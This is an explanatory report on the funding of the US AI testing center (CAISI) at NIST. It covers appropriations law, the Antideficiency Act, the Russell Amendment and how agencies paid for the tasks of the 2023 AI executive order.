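# How US AI safety bodies created by executive order are funded

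## Executive orders, authorizations and appropriations

The US government's center for testing the most capable AI models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its counterpart in the United Kingdom, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Presidents of both parties have assigned AI safety work to federal agencies by executive order, a written directive from the president, and the center grew out of one such order. An order can assign work, but Congress provides the money through separate laws, passed on their own timetable. These spending laws are only loosely connected to executive orders and to the laws that found agencies, so the lack of a founding statute may not explain the center's small budget.

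### The US center and its British counterpart

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers and run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They also assess foreign models, recently GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It became CAISSI in fall 2026, adopting "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.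 The exact date of this change is unclear, but NIST's *Super intelligence* page (2017) had the new term by September 30, 2026, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12. The center's current list of tasks matches, almost word for word, the one in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* on the 2025 renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is still the more convenient name for the center across all three periods.

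President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (the 2023 order) did not itself create CAISI. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), never mentions an AI safety institute. Section 4.1 directs the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop guidelines for building safe AI, benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities, and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, all within 270 days. But the order does establish a White House AI Council, in Section 12, and elsewhere it requires an advisory board under the Department of Homeland Security and an AI task force at the Department of Health and Human Services.

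Commerce announced the institute two days later, on November 1, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, as Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported. In its press release, the Department of Commerce (2023) presented the institute as support for the responsibilities that the order had given the department. The department therefore created CAISI itself, inside an existing agency, to do work that a president had ordered.

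Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation did not by itself close the center, because the order had not created it. But the center had no authorizing statute either. In June 2026 the House Science Committee was still advancing a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

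The British government set up a counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It too tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Commerce named it as a partner on the day it announced the American institute.

### What each instrument does

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes that power as an accepted part of the presidency. Each order must still rest on the president's constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated, and an order that does so has the force of law. As the basis for an institution, an order has two weaknesses: any later president can revoke it, and it cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated (Congressional Research Service, *Executive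 Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024).

An authorization is a law that creates a body or program and may state how much Congress could later spend on it, but it provides no money. The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes two kinds of provision that the word covers. Enabling or "organic" statutes set up an agency or give it a function, while authorizations of appropriations offer guidance on future funding. A single act often contains both.

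An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum from the Treasury for a stated purpose. The agency can then take on obligations, which are legal commitments to spend, for example by signing a contract or employing staff.

House and Senate rules call for Congress to authorize an agency or program before appropriating money for it. The House adopted its rule in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces the House rule to complaints that arguments over new policy were holding up the spending bills. The Constitution requires only that money leave the Treasury under an appropriation "made by Law".

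Suppose a president orders the Transportation Department to open an Office of Tunnel Safety, which has no founding law and no appropriation that names it. The office may still be able to operate and employ inspectors if an existing statute is broad enough to cover tunnel inspection and the department already has money for that purpose.

Now suppose Congress passes a Tunnel Safety Act, which creates the office, requires it to inspect every road tunnel once a year, and authorizes $30 million a year for five years. The office now has a statute but no new money. Congress can later appropriate $30 million, $4 million, or nothing. Even an authorization of "not less than" $30 million would not change this, since the House has held that such wording does not compel an appropriation. The office is still legally required to inspect the tunnels. Saturno cites an 1886 Supreme Court case for the principle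 that a mere failure to provide enough money does not repeal a statutory duty.

Congress can also fund an office without a current authorization. For example, it might never pass the Tunnel Safety Act, or let it expire, but still put $12 million for the office in the year's spending bill. A House member may then object that the money has no authorization. The president's order would not by itself overcome the objection, because House precedent requires proof that the order derives from a statute. A general highway safety law might be enough, since the House accepts broad grants of authority, and the House can also waive its rule against unauthorized appropriations in advance. The Senate's rule is narrower and applies mostly to amendments that individual senators offer during debate. Once the bill becomes law, the objection no longer has any effect because the appropriation, in the words of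 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, "carries its own authorization".

Congress often funds programs that have no current authorization. The Congressional Budget Office linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 authorizations that had expired. The lack of a statute exposes a program to a procedural objection, but Congress regularly overcomes such objections and funds the program anyway. The missing statute therefore cannot alone explain why CAISI's budget is small. A founding law might still help, because an authorized amount acts as a recommendation from the committee that handles the subject, though under the chambers' rules it can also limit the appropriation.

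### A budget year in order

The US fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Agencies start preparing each year's budget long before the year begins. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST using its FY2026 money while Congress worked on the FY2027 budget and officials began preparing the one for FY2028. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which then sends a request to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office.

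The president then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The FY2027 request dates from April 2026, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026), about two months before Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI and cybersecurity (the June 2026 order) on June 2. When a president signs an order after the budget request has gone out, the administration has missed the normal opportunity to ask Congress to fund it.

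The president's budget request is a proposal, and the House and Senate appropriations committees can differ widely from it when they write their own bills in sessions called markups. For FY2027, the president requested $854.0 million for NIST, while the House markup came to $1,299.8 million. Both chambers must then pass the same text and send it to the president to sign.

The final act comes with an explanatory statement, a committee document that sets out how the money in the act should be divided. Funding for a small unit inside a large agency is often specified there. The FY2026 statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The legal weight of such directions is not straightforward. The statement for another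 of that year's acts, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, states that it "indicates Congressional intent". But Saturno reports the Government Accountability Office's principle that legislative history is not legislation, so the wording of the act itself determines what Congress meant.

NIST's main research account grew from $857.2 million in FY2025 to $1,249.2 million in FY2026, but funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell by $13.3 million. The FY2026 total included $405.3 million for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen.

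The funding process continues after the president signs an appropriations act. The FY2026 act requires a spending plan from NIST's director, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*, and Gates and Szakal list the executive branch's review of that plan as a separate stage.

If Congress does not finish its spending bills on time, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. Congress passed one unusually early for FY2027. The House cleared it on September 1, 2026, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It lasts until December 11. At the end of November, neither chamber had finished the 12 annual spending bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and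 Senator Mike Rounds expected another resolution to run until February or March. If Congress passes neither another resolution nor the full bills, funding lapses and the government partly shuts down.

A continuing resolution funds an agency at last year's rate, which reflects last year's duties, so it causes more difficulty for an agency that has just received new tasks than for one whose work has not changed. Congress can write in exceptions, called anomalies, for particular programs. It can also add money during the year through a supplemental appropriation. *The Appropriations Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes these as typically a response to urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters, and an AI testing program would have to compete for the money on the same grounds.

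### Unfunded mandates

The phrase "unfunded mandate" usually means a duty that the federal government places on states, cities or counties without paying for it. Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 in response to complaints about those costs. It can also mean a task given to a federal agency without new money to carry it out, which is the sense relevant to CAISI. People use the phrase in this sense for at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

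Sometimes there is no new money, as with the 2023 order. It gave NIST a long list of tasks with deadlines, and Section 13 made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order's only dollar figure, up to $2 million for small-business prizes, concerned priorities within an existing fund at another agency. NIST had to start with what it already had, and only Congress could add to that.

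In other cases Congress provides some money, but too little for the job. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this is true of CAISI. It counted about $15 million for FY2026, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for technology projects. It then estimated the staff, computing and program costs of CAISI's assigned tasks and concluded that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. The $11 million gap depends on how the think tank interprets those tasks, and would be smaller for a narrower center. It is less disputed that CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in the administration that gave CAISI much of its work, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center "can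 certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

The remaining possibility is that Congress has appropriated the money but the agency has not spent it. A spending plan may be waiting for approval, or managers may be unable to hire the people they want. An agency told to spend "up to" $10 million on a center can also stop at $6 million without breaching the instruction. A larger appropriation would not fix these problems, because the decisions that hold the money back are made within the executive branch.

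## Why an executive order cannot supply its own money

Officials carry out an executive order by signing contracts and employing staff, and both require an appropriation. This requirement comes from the Constitution and from a few statutes in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law that governs public money.

### The Constitution and the spending statutes

The Appropriations Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A law has to pass both chambers of Congress, so an executive order, which the president signs alone, does not qualify. Even powers that the president holds directly under the Constitution "cannot direct spending from the Treasury without an appropriation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025). A president may therefore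 have good grounds to order AI testing for national security but no money to pay for it.

Section 1301 of Title 31, known as the purpose statute, allows agencies to spend each appropriation only on the "objects" for which Congress made it. NIST, for example, receives one appropriation for research and another for construction, so it cannot use leftover construction money to employ people to test AI models.

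The Antideficiency Act limits how much agencies can spend. Congress passed its first provisions in 1870 because agencies were using up a year's money early and asking for more, which forced Congress to either pay or let their work stop. The Congressional Research Service calls this a "coercive deficiency". Under section 1341, officials may not take on obligations "exceeding an amount available in an appropriation", or commit the government to pay "before an appropriation is made" unless another law allows it.

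Section 1342 also bars agencies from accepting most unpaid work. In 1884, temporary workers at the Interior Department's Indian Office, which had no money for their wages, asked Congress to pay them. Congress paid them but told agencies to stop accepting "voluntary services". Agencies may still accept such services in emergencies that threaten life or property, but not for regular government work that could stop without imminent danger. The Justice Department also allows unpaid service if the person clearly gives up any claim to pay and no statute fixes a salary for the job. CAISI could perhaps take on a visiting expert on those terms, but it could not operate with staff who expect Congress to pay them later.

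Suppose a president orders NIST to rent $40 million of computing power for model tests, but NIST has only $10 million it can lawfully use. The director can sign a contract for $10 million. Signing for the other $30 million would violate section 1341, despite the president's order and even if Congress seemed certain to approve the money the next month.

### Who enforces the rules

Courts play a small part in enforcement. Agency lawyers usually decide first whether a payment is legal, with guidance from the Justice Department and the Office of Management and Budget, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) then issues decisions on disputed cases. An agency head who learns of an Antideficiency Act violation must report it to the president, Congress and GAO, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* page.

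The penalties apply to individual officials. An official who breaks the act can be suspended without pay or dismissed, and one who does so "knowingly and willfully" can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both, according to *Antideficiency Act Background*. Agencies sent GAO nine reports of violations in FY2025. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, GAO has found no sign that anyone has ever been tried under the act. The think tank still believes the threat improves compliance, and it quotes a tax official who said "we take it very seriously".

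GAO's rulings often come too late to stop a payment. Brookings' *New data on GAO's role in appropriations oversight* found an average wait of 436 days across 126 decisions, longer than a fiscal year. The Interior Department had already spent national park recreation fees on trash collection and restroom cleaning when GAO found, after the 2018–19 shutdown, that doing so broke the purpose statute, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025).

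The more effective sanction has traditionally been the next year's budget. If an agency ignores the appropriations committees' intent, the committees can cut its funds or attach restrictions. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* argues that this system is breaking down because the second Trump administration has sidelined the officials who provided internal checks, while the committees have been largely passive. Much of that dispute concerns a president who refuses to spend money that Congress has provided, which is the reverse of the problem here.

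But presidents have spent money that Congress had not provided. The Obama administration made payments under the Affordable Care Act that courts found Congress had not appropriated, according to *Appropriations Presidentialism* (2025). During the 2025 shutdown, the Trump administration looked for ways to keep paying the military after the money for salaries had expired. David Super, a law professor, called this "a very overt violation of the Antideficiency Act" in Axios' *Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law* (2025).

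By law, an executive order cannot supply its own money, but a determined president can sometimes get around that rule. Health insurance subsidies and soldiers' pay have large constituencies, though. NIST officials seem less likely to risk their careers by signing an unfunded contract for AI testing.

### The Russell Amendment

Congress has also tried to stop presidents from using other agencies' money to keep running the bodies they create. Section 1347 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code bars an agency "in existence for more than one year" from using "amounts otherwise available for obligation to pay its expenses" unless it has "a specific appropriation or specific authorization by law". A president cannot restart the one-year period by replacing one body with a similar one under a new order. Other agencies also cannot pay to continue the work of a body that has lost its funds under this section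 unless Congress specifically allows it.

The section began as a rider that Senator Richard Russell of Georgia attached to a 1944 spending bill. Its main target was the Committee on Fair Employment Practices, which was acting against racial discrimination in employment. President Franklin Roosevelt had created the committee by executive order. The Justice Department's *Advisory Committees* (1979) notes that Russell opposed the early civil rights movement. He presented his purpose more broadly, as preserving Congress's power to create agencies. He accepted that a president might need to set up an agency quickly in wartime, but saw no excuse for continuing it beyond 12 months without giving Congress a chance to fund it. The budget bureau told him that the rider would affect about 13 agencies.

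The original text, in Public Law 358 (1944), covered "any agency or instrumentality including those established by Executive order". Congress shortened this to "agency" when it reorganized Title 31 in 1982, but the official notes describe the change as tidying the language, so the older wording is still a good guide to the meaning.

Government lawyers have since narrowed the amendment, according to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008). The Justice Department's 1979 opinion exempted bodies that only give advice. Under that opinion, a group becomes an "agency" covered by the amendment only if an official gives it "actual authority to take substantive action" for the government. In 1982 the department applied the amendment to a council under the US Information Agency because the council would solicit contributions as well as advise.

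Another passage in the 1979 opinion matters more for CAISI. If a statute authorizes a function and an appropriation is available to support it, the body doing the work needs no additional authorization merely because it has existed for more than a year. The opinion cited a 1977 GAO decision about a national commission for International Women's Year. GAO had let the State Department contribute because the department had a general statutory duty to take part in international activities. Other agencies could not contribute because GAO found nothing in their statutes that covered the commission's work.

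#### Does it reach CAISI?

CAISI has existed for well over a year, and its name changes do not matter because it has remained the same unit. The exemption for advisory bodies does not fit it well either, because its staff do more than advise.

CAISI's position inside NIST is a better defense against Section 1347. NIST has its own founding statute and annual appropriations, and a law passed in early 2021 directs it to work on measurement and voluntary standards for AI. On the Justice Department's reading, CAISI can keep operating as long as its tests fall within those functions and NIST's research appropriation covers them. The FY2026 explanatory statement also names the center, though this less clearly counts as a "specific appropriation". Section 1347 is therefore probably not why CAISI's budget is small.

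This conclusion depends on a generous reading by executive branch lawyers. They acknowledged a possible stricter reading, under which any agency more than a year old would need specific authorization to spend. They had been asked whether the amendment covered advisory committees, and they knew of no court decision on that question. Their reading would not help if a president gave CAISI work that no NIST statute covers, such as licensing AI models.

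The consequences for an official who broke section 1347 are also uncertain. GAO holds that spending against a prohibition in any statute can violate the Antideficiency Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department counts only limits in the law that provides the money. Section 1347 is permanent law, separate from each year's appropriations, so on the department's view a breach would be illegal but would not trigger the act's penalties.

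#### Does it reach a White House task force?

A task force has no parent agency, such as NIST, to fund it, but its members may have money. In 1945, less than a year after the Russell Amendment, Congress allowed agencies to pay for interagency groups that work on matters of common interest, if the paying agency has a representative in the group. GAO treats this as an exception to the one-year limit. The White House AI Council seems to fit this exception. It consisted mainly of the heads of departments and agencies, and the 2023 order that established it lasted almost 15 months.

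Even under this exception, each agency needs an appropriation whose purpose covers the group's work, and pooling money does not widen that purpose. An older restriction, in section 1346, bars payments to boards and commissions that are not "authorized by law". Congress passed it in 1909 after President Theodore Roosevelt set up a Commission on Fine Arts without asking lawmakers. Within months, the attorney general decided that authorization "in a general way" was enough.

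A White House office with its own staff and real power, but no statute authorizing its work, would be the most exposed to section 1347. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, had some of these features. An order of January 20, 2025 created it and set it to run until July 4, 2026, well over a year. It is hard to judge whether DOGE met section 1347's requirements, because its budget and staffing were "largely a mystery", according to PolitiFact's *What powers do Musk and DOGE have to close agencies*.

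### "Subject to the availability of appropriations"

Presidents usually acknowledge these limits in their orders. Section 5 of the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The 2023 order contained the same condition.

The clause adds little to the law, because the Antideficiency Act would bind the agencies anyway. Its value is mostly practical, because it lets an official who has no money for a task delay or reduce it without disobeying the president. Suppose an order gives an agency 60 days to build a testing program, but the agency has already committed its funds to salaries and contracts. The agency can begin with a smaller program, wait for its next appropriation, or tell the White House that it cannot start. The clause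 does not excuse the agency from its statutory duties or require anyone to ask Congress for more money.

The clause offers less protection to an agency with a large and flexible budget, because money can be legally available even when managers had planned to use it for something else. A NIST director who objected to a new task could rarely claim that the research account was empty and would have to argue that other work mattered more, an argument the president can overrule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear how agencies may fund the new requirements.

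People outside the government cannot force an agency to carry out such an order. The same section of the June 2026 order states that it does not "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. This is because such an order is an instruction from the president to subordinates, and the president can insist on it, extend its deadlines, or forget about it. An AI company that wants the government to test its model, or a campaign group that wants guidelines by the promised date, has no legal claim to either unless a statute provides one.

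Despite the disclaimer, if an agency broke a statute or violated the Constitution while following the order, someone harmed by that violation could still sue. The lawsuit might stop the unlawful action, but it would not make the agency complete the tasks the president assigned.

### The Peace Corps

The Peace Corps shows how a president can start an agency within these rules. President Kennedy created it on March 1, 1961, through Executive Order 10924. The order drew its legal authority from the Mutual Security Act of 1954, which governed foreign aid at the time, and directed the secretary of state to pay for the agency with money Congress had already appropriated under that act.

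Kennedy expected this arrangement to be temporary. On the day he signed the order, he asked Congress for a permanent Peace Corps. The Peace Corps Act, which he signed on September 22, authorized up to $40 million for FY1962, and Congress then appropriated $30 million. The agency had a statute and its own money in about seven months, within the one-year limit of the Russell Amendment.

CAISI also began inside an existing department, but Congress has not passed a founding statute for it. The comparison is limited because Kennedy's party controlled both chambers and he made the Peace Corps a personal priority from the start. His example shows that a body created by executive order can go on to receive regular funding, but not how often Congress will provide it.

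### How far existing money can stretch

Congress often appropriates large sums for broad purposes, so it may seem that a president could fund CAISI by ordering NIST to use money it already has. NIST's main research account came to about $844 million in FY2026, excluding the outside projects that members of Congress chose. CAISI would need roughly $70 million more to match its British counterpart, which is about 8% of that account.

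Much of this objection is legally correct. When Congress provides a lump sum and sets no relevant restrictions on how to divide it, the agency decides. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program, funded from a lump sum, for children with disabilities in the Southwest. The Supreme Court held that courts cannot review such choices under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions. A president can use the same freedom to direct a good deal of AI safety work without any new appropriation.

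But an order cannot increase the lump sum. Each dollar that moves to CAISI has to come from other work at NIST, whose laboratory budget had already shrunk in FY2026. Much of the account also goes to permanent staff and long-running research, and once an agency has obligated money to a contract or grant, it cannot use it elsewhere. The 8% figure therefore understates the difficulty, because the cuts would fall on the part of the budget not already committed.

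Congress can also remove an agency's flexibility by naming a sum for a particular item. The agency must then use the specific appropriation for that item and cannot add to it from a general one. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* illustrates this rule with a dispute over nuclear waste. Congress had provided $190 million for waste disposal activities in FY2004 and, separately, $1 million for Nevada to oversee them. Nevada asked for a share of the larger sum. A federal appeals court refused in 2005 because the $1 million seemed to bar any grants to the state from the larger fund.

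This rule could work against CAISI. If Congress wrote "$10 million for CAISI" into the text of an appropriations act, the center would have a specific appropriation, which would remove any doubt about section 1347. But NIST could then be unable to supplement the $10 million from its general research money. A center without its own line in the act may have more room to grow, if NIST's leaders want it to.

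The remaining constraint is political. Agencies generally ask the leaders of the appropriations committees before they depart from the spending plans Congress had in mind. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* implies that the committees have no constitutional power to veto such a change, but agencies consult them anyway because the same committees write the next year's bill. A president who moved $70 million to CAISI over their objections might succeed for a year, but the next appropriation for NIST might then be smaller or prohibit the move.

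## How agencies paid for the tasks of the 2023 order

The 2023 order gave NIST nine tasks, most of them due within 270 days, but no money to do them. NIST still delivered most of the documents on time, relying mainly on its own staff and existing funds, with some help from other agencies and companies. These methods worked well enough for writing guidance but are less suited to testing AI models, which requires staff and computing every year.

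### Nine tasks and their deadlines

The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline*. The tasks below come from NIST's list of its responsibilities, and most of the results come from NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, a status sheet dated October 9, 2024.

| Task | Deadline | Result by October 2024 |
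|---|---|---|
| Guide to managing the risks of generative AI | July 26, 2024 | Final version out on July 26 |
| Guide to secure software development for AI | July 26, 2024 | Final version out on July 26 |
| Plan for global work on AI standards | July 26, 2024 | Final version out on July 26 |
| Guidelines for red-teaming advanced models | July 26, 2024 | First draft out on July 26 |
| Initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | July 26, 2024 | ARIA, an evaluation program, announced in May |
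| Testing environments, with other agencies | July 26, 2024 | Dioptra, a software testbed, out in July |
| Report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content | June 26, 2024 | Memo sent to the White House; detailed report unfinished |
| Effort with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | April 27, 2024 | Under way |
| Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a way to protect personal data | October 29, 2024 | Draft out; final version "due out soon" |

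The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that agencies had finished every 270-day task on schedule. This is broadly accurate for NIST, which released four publications on the day of the deadline. But the standard for finishing a task was sometimes low. The order required NIST only to start work on DNA screening and to launch an initiative on benchmarks. The White House also counted the red-teaming guidelines as complete, although CAISI had published only a draft for comment. Stanford HAI, a university institute, tracked progress on each requirement but last updated its record on June 18, so that record can't be used to independently check the White House's July claim.

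NIST also had a head start. It had published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and set up a working group on generative AI that June, four months before the order. According to a timeline NIST (2024) showed its advisory committee, the agency asked for public input in December 2023, released drafts in April 2024 and closed the comment period in June. Congress did not pass NIST's FY2024 appropriation until March 2024, so the agency must have done much of the drafting under a continuing resolution.

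### Staff and money already at NIST

The simplest way to take on a new task is to assign existing staff to it, as long as the agency's appropriation covers the work. In the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024*, Congress gave NIST's main research account $1,080 million for the agency's "necessary expenses", a description broad enough to include AI guidance. Congress reserved $222.8 million of this for outside projects that its members had chosen, which left about $857 million for NIST's own work. This remainder probably paid the staff who produced the documents required by the order, although NIST's status sheet gives no costs. Budget documents rarely show what work reassigned staff would otherwise have done.

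NIST can also use money left over from earlier years. Many appropriations expire after a year or two, but NIST's research money remains available until the agency spends it. The research account carried $51.2 million into FY2025 and $81.0 million into FY2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Such a balance can pay for equipment or a short contract, but it is a poor source of salaries because the agency can spend it only once.

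The same document suggests that money was not the only constraint on NIST's AI work. In FY2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, or 75%. It obligated 98% of the appropriation for its research account as a whole. The remaining $12.8 million for AI was more than CAISI's entire annual appropriation of $10 million. FY2025 was an unusual year, with a change of administration and reported plans to dismiss staff, and NIST expected to catch up in FY2026 by obligating $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million. Even so, a larger appropriation in FY2025 might only have left more money unobligated.

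Managers who want to spend more on AI than its budget line provides can reprogram funds, which means moving money between activities within one appropriation account. Section 505 of the annual Commerce spending act requires 15 days' notice to the House and Senate appropriations committees for certain changes, such as using the money to reorganize or rename an office. GAO's *Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General* (2020) describes such notice as a compromise between flexibility for agencies and control by Congress.

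Reprogramming can be hard to identify because the spending act does not list every activity within a lump sum. GAO checks the explanatory statement and committee reports, and then the agency's budget documents, to see how the sum is divided. In the 2020 case, Commerce's inspector general had reorganized the office's audit and administrative work. GAO found no reprogramming because the office had not moved money between its programs or between types of expense, such as salaries and equipment. By the same reasoning, NIST could reassign people within its AI program without telling Congress, but moving salary money from quantum research to AI would be reprogramming.

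Section 505 requires only notice, and in GAO's view an agency may legally go ahead once it has complied. In practice, the committees have more power. Under the Department of Commerce's *Reprogramming and/or Transfer(s) of Budgetary and Personnel Resources* (2017), which also covers balances from earlier years, NIST should tell the department's budget office at least 60 days before such a change. That office then obtains approval from the Office of Management and Budget and notifies Congress, and it goes ahead without congressional approval in "very few cases". Sixty days is more than a fifth of the time NIST had for most of the order's tasks, so reprogramming suits a lasting change of priorities better than an urgent deadline.

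### Money and staff from other agencies

An agency needs legal authority to transfer money from one appropriation account to another. The FY2024 act let Commerce transfer up to 5% of an appropriation if the receiving account grew by no more than 10% and the department followed the section 505 procedure. Congress kept the same limits for FY2026 in *Public Law 119–74* (2026). Under these rules, Commerce could have moved up to $8.4 million from NIST's $168 million construction account to AI research in FY2024. This would have almost matched CAISI's first appropriation of up to $10 million, but it would have left less money for laboratories that badly needed repairs.

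CAISI received money from outside the department. On July 19, 2024, a week before the order's main deadline, the Technology Modernization Fund awarded it $10 million for evaluation tools, model testing and research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the money would "build the foundation" of the new center. The award equaled CAISI's appropriation for the year but was temporary. The Institute for Progress calls it a loan, while Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024). Stevens and Representative Obernolte had unsuccessfully sought another $10 million in regular appropriations.

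One agency can also pay another to do work for it. The Economy Act of 1932 allows this if the paying agency has money for the purpose and a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The paying agency gets access to skills it lacks, but the money still has to come out of its own budget.

Agencies seem to have divided the tasks of the 2023 order among themselves more than they paid each other to do them. The order, as published in the Federal Register, assigned the Energy Department its own program to test AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The department was to use existing tools where possible and to carry out its plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. By July 2024 the department had expanded its testing facilities, which spared NIST that expense.

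Agencies can also lend each other staff, an arrangement known as a detail. The borrower normally has to repay the salary. GAO has held since 1985 that lending staff for free generally breaks the purpose statute, unless the work also serves the lender's mission or costs it very little. Under the Commerce spending acts, NIST and other Commerce agencies may lend an employee to the secretary's office without full repayment for no more than 180 days a year, which makes it harder for a secretary to build up a staff at the agencies' expense. Congress can relax such rules. The FY2024 act let the White House's National Space Council borrow staff from other agencies for free, but its provisions for NIST contain nothing similar.

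NIST also depends heavily on people from outside the government. In January 2025, it had about 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Guests can bring scarce AI skills, but they eventually leave and take their experience with them.

### Gifts and the National AI Research Resource

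Section 3302 of Title 31 requires officials to pass money they receive, including money from companies or foundations, to the Treasury unless Congress has allowed their agency to keep it. Congress makes many exceptions. For example, the FY2024 act let the National Ocean Service keep donations for marine sanctuaries, and permanent statutes allow Commerce and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to accept gifts for their work. Without the general rule, an agency with rich donors could escape much of Congress's control. Gifts can also create conflicts of interest. If an AI company paid for CAISI's computers, it would be helping to fund the tests of its own products.

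CAISI has relied on in-kind help. More than 200 companies and organizations joined a consortium to work with it on the order's tasks, FedScoop reported, and in August 2024 it signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST (2024). Companies can give the center access to their models at little cost to either side, but the center still needs its own experts and computing power to test them properly.

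The National AI Research Resource relied much more on gifts. The project aims to give university researchers the kind of computing power that large AI companies have. The 2023 order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and about 25 companies and nonprofits.

The chipmaker Nvidia promised $30 million in technology over two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Of this, $24 million was computing time on its DGX platform, according to FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot*. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, and access to AI models, according to its *Broadening AI innovation* (2024). Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. The organizers expected federal agencies and private donors to contribute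 roughly equal shares, each worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. The companies valued their own products, and providing the computing time may have cost them much less than the figures given.

By July 2024, the pilot had given computing time or other resources to more than 80 research teams, including some working on AI safety and deepfake detection. But it did not pay researchers directly, so teams still needed other funding for salaries. Some donors also limited their contributions to particular uses.

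Later gifts gave donors more influence over the research. In August 2025, Microsoft offered up to three projects up to $3.5 million each in credits, which the teams had to use by June 15, 2026, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The company sought projects in fields such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

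The pilot was also small compared with the original plan. The federal task force that designed the resource estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Initial contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft were about 2% of that amount. Members of Congress have introduced bills to make the resource permanent.

### Strain at NIST in 2024

While NIST was carrying out the order, Congress cut the agency's overall budget by nearly 12% for FY2024. Taylor (2024) reports in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that Locascio told a House Science Committee hearing in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programs. The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that new responsibilities would take "focus away from core NIST programs".

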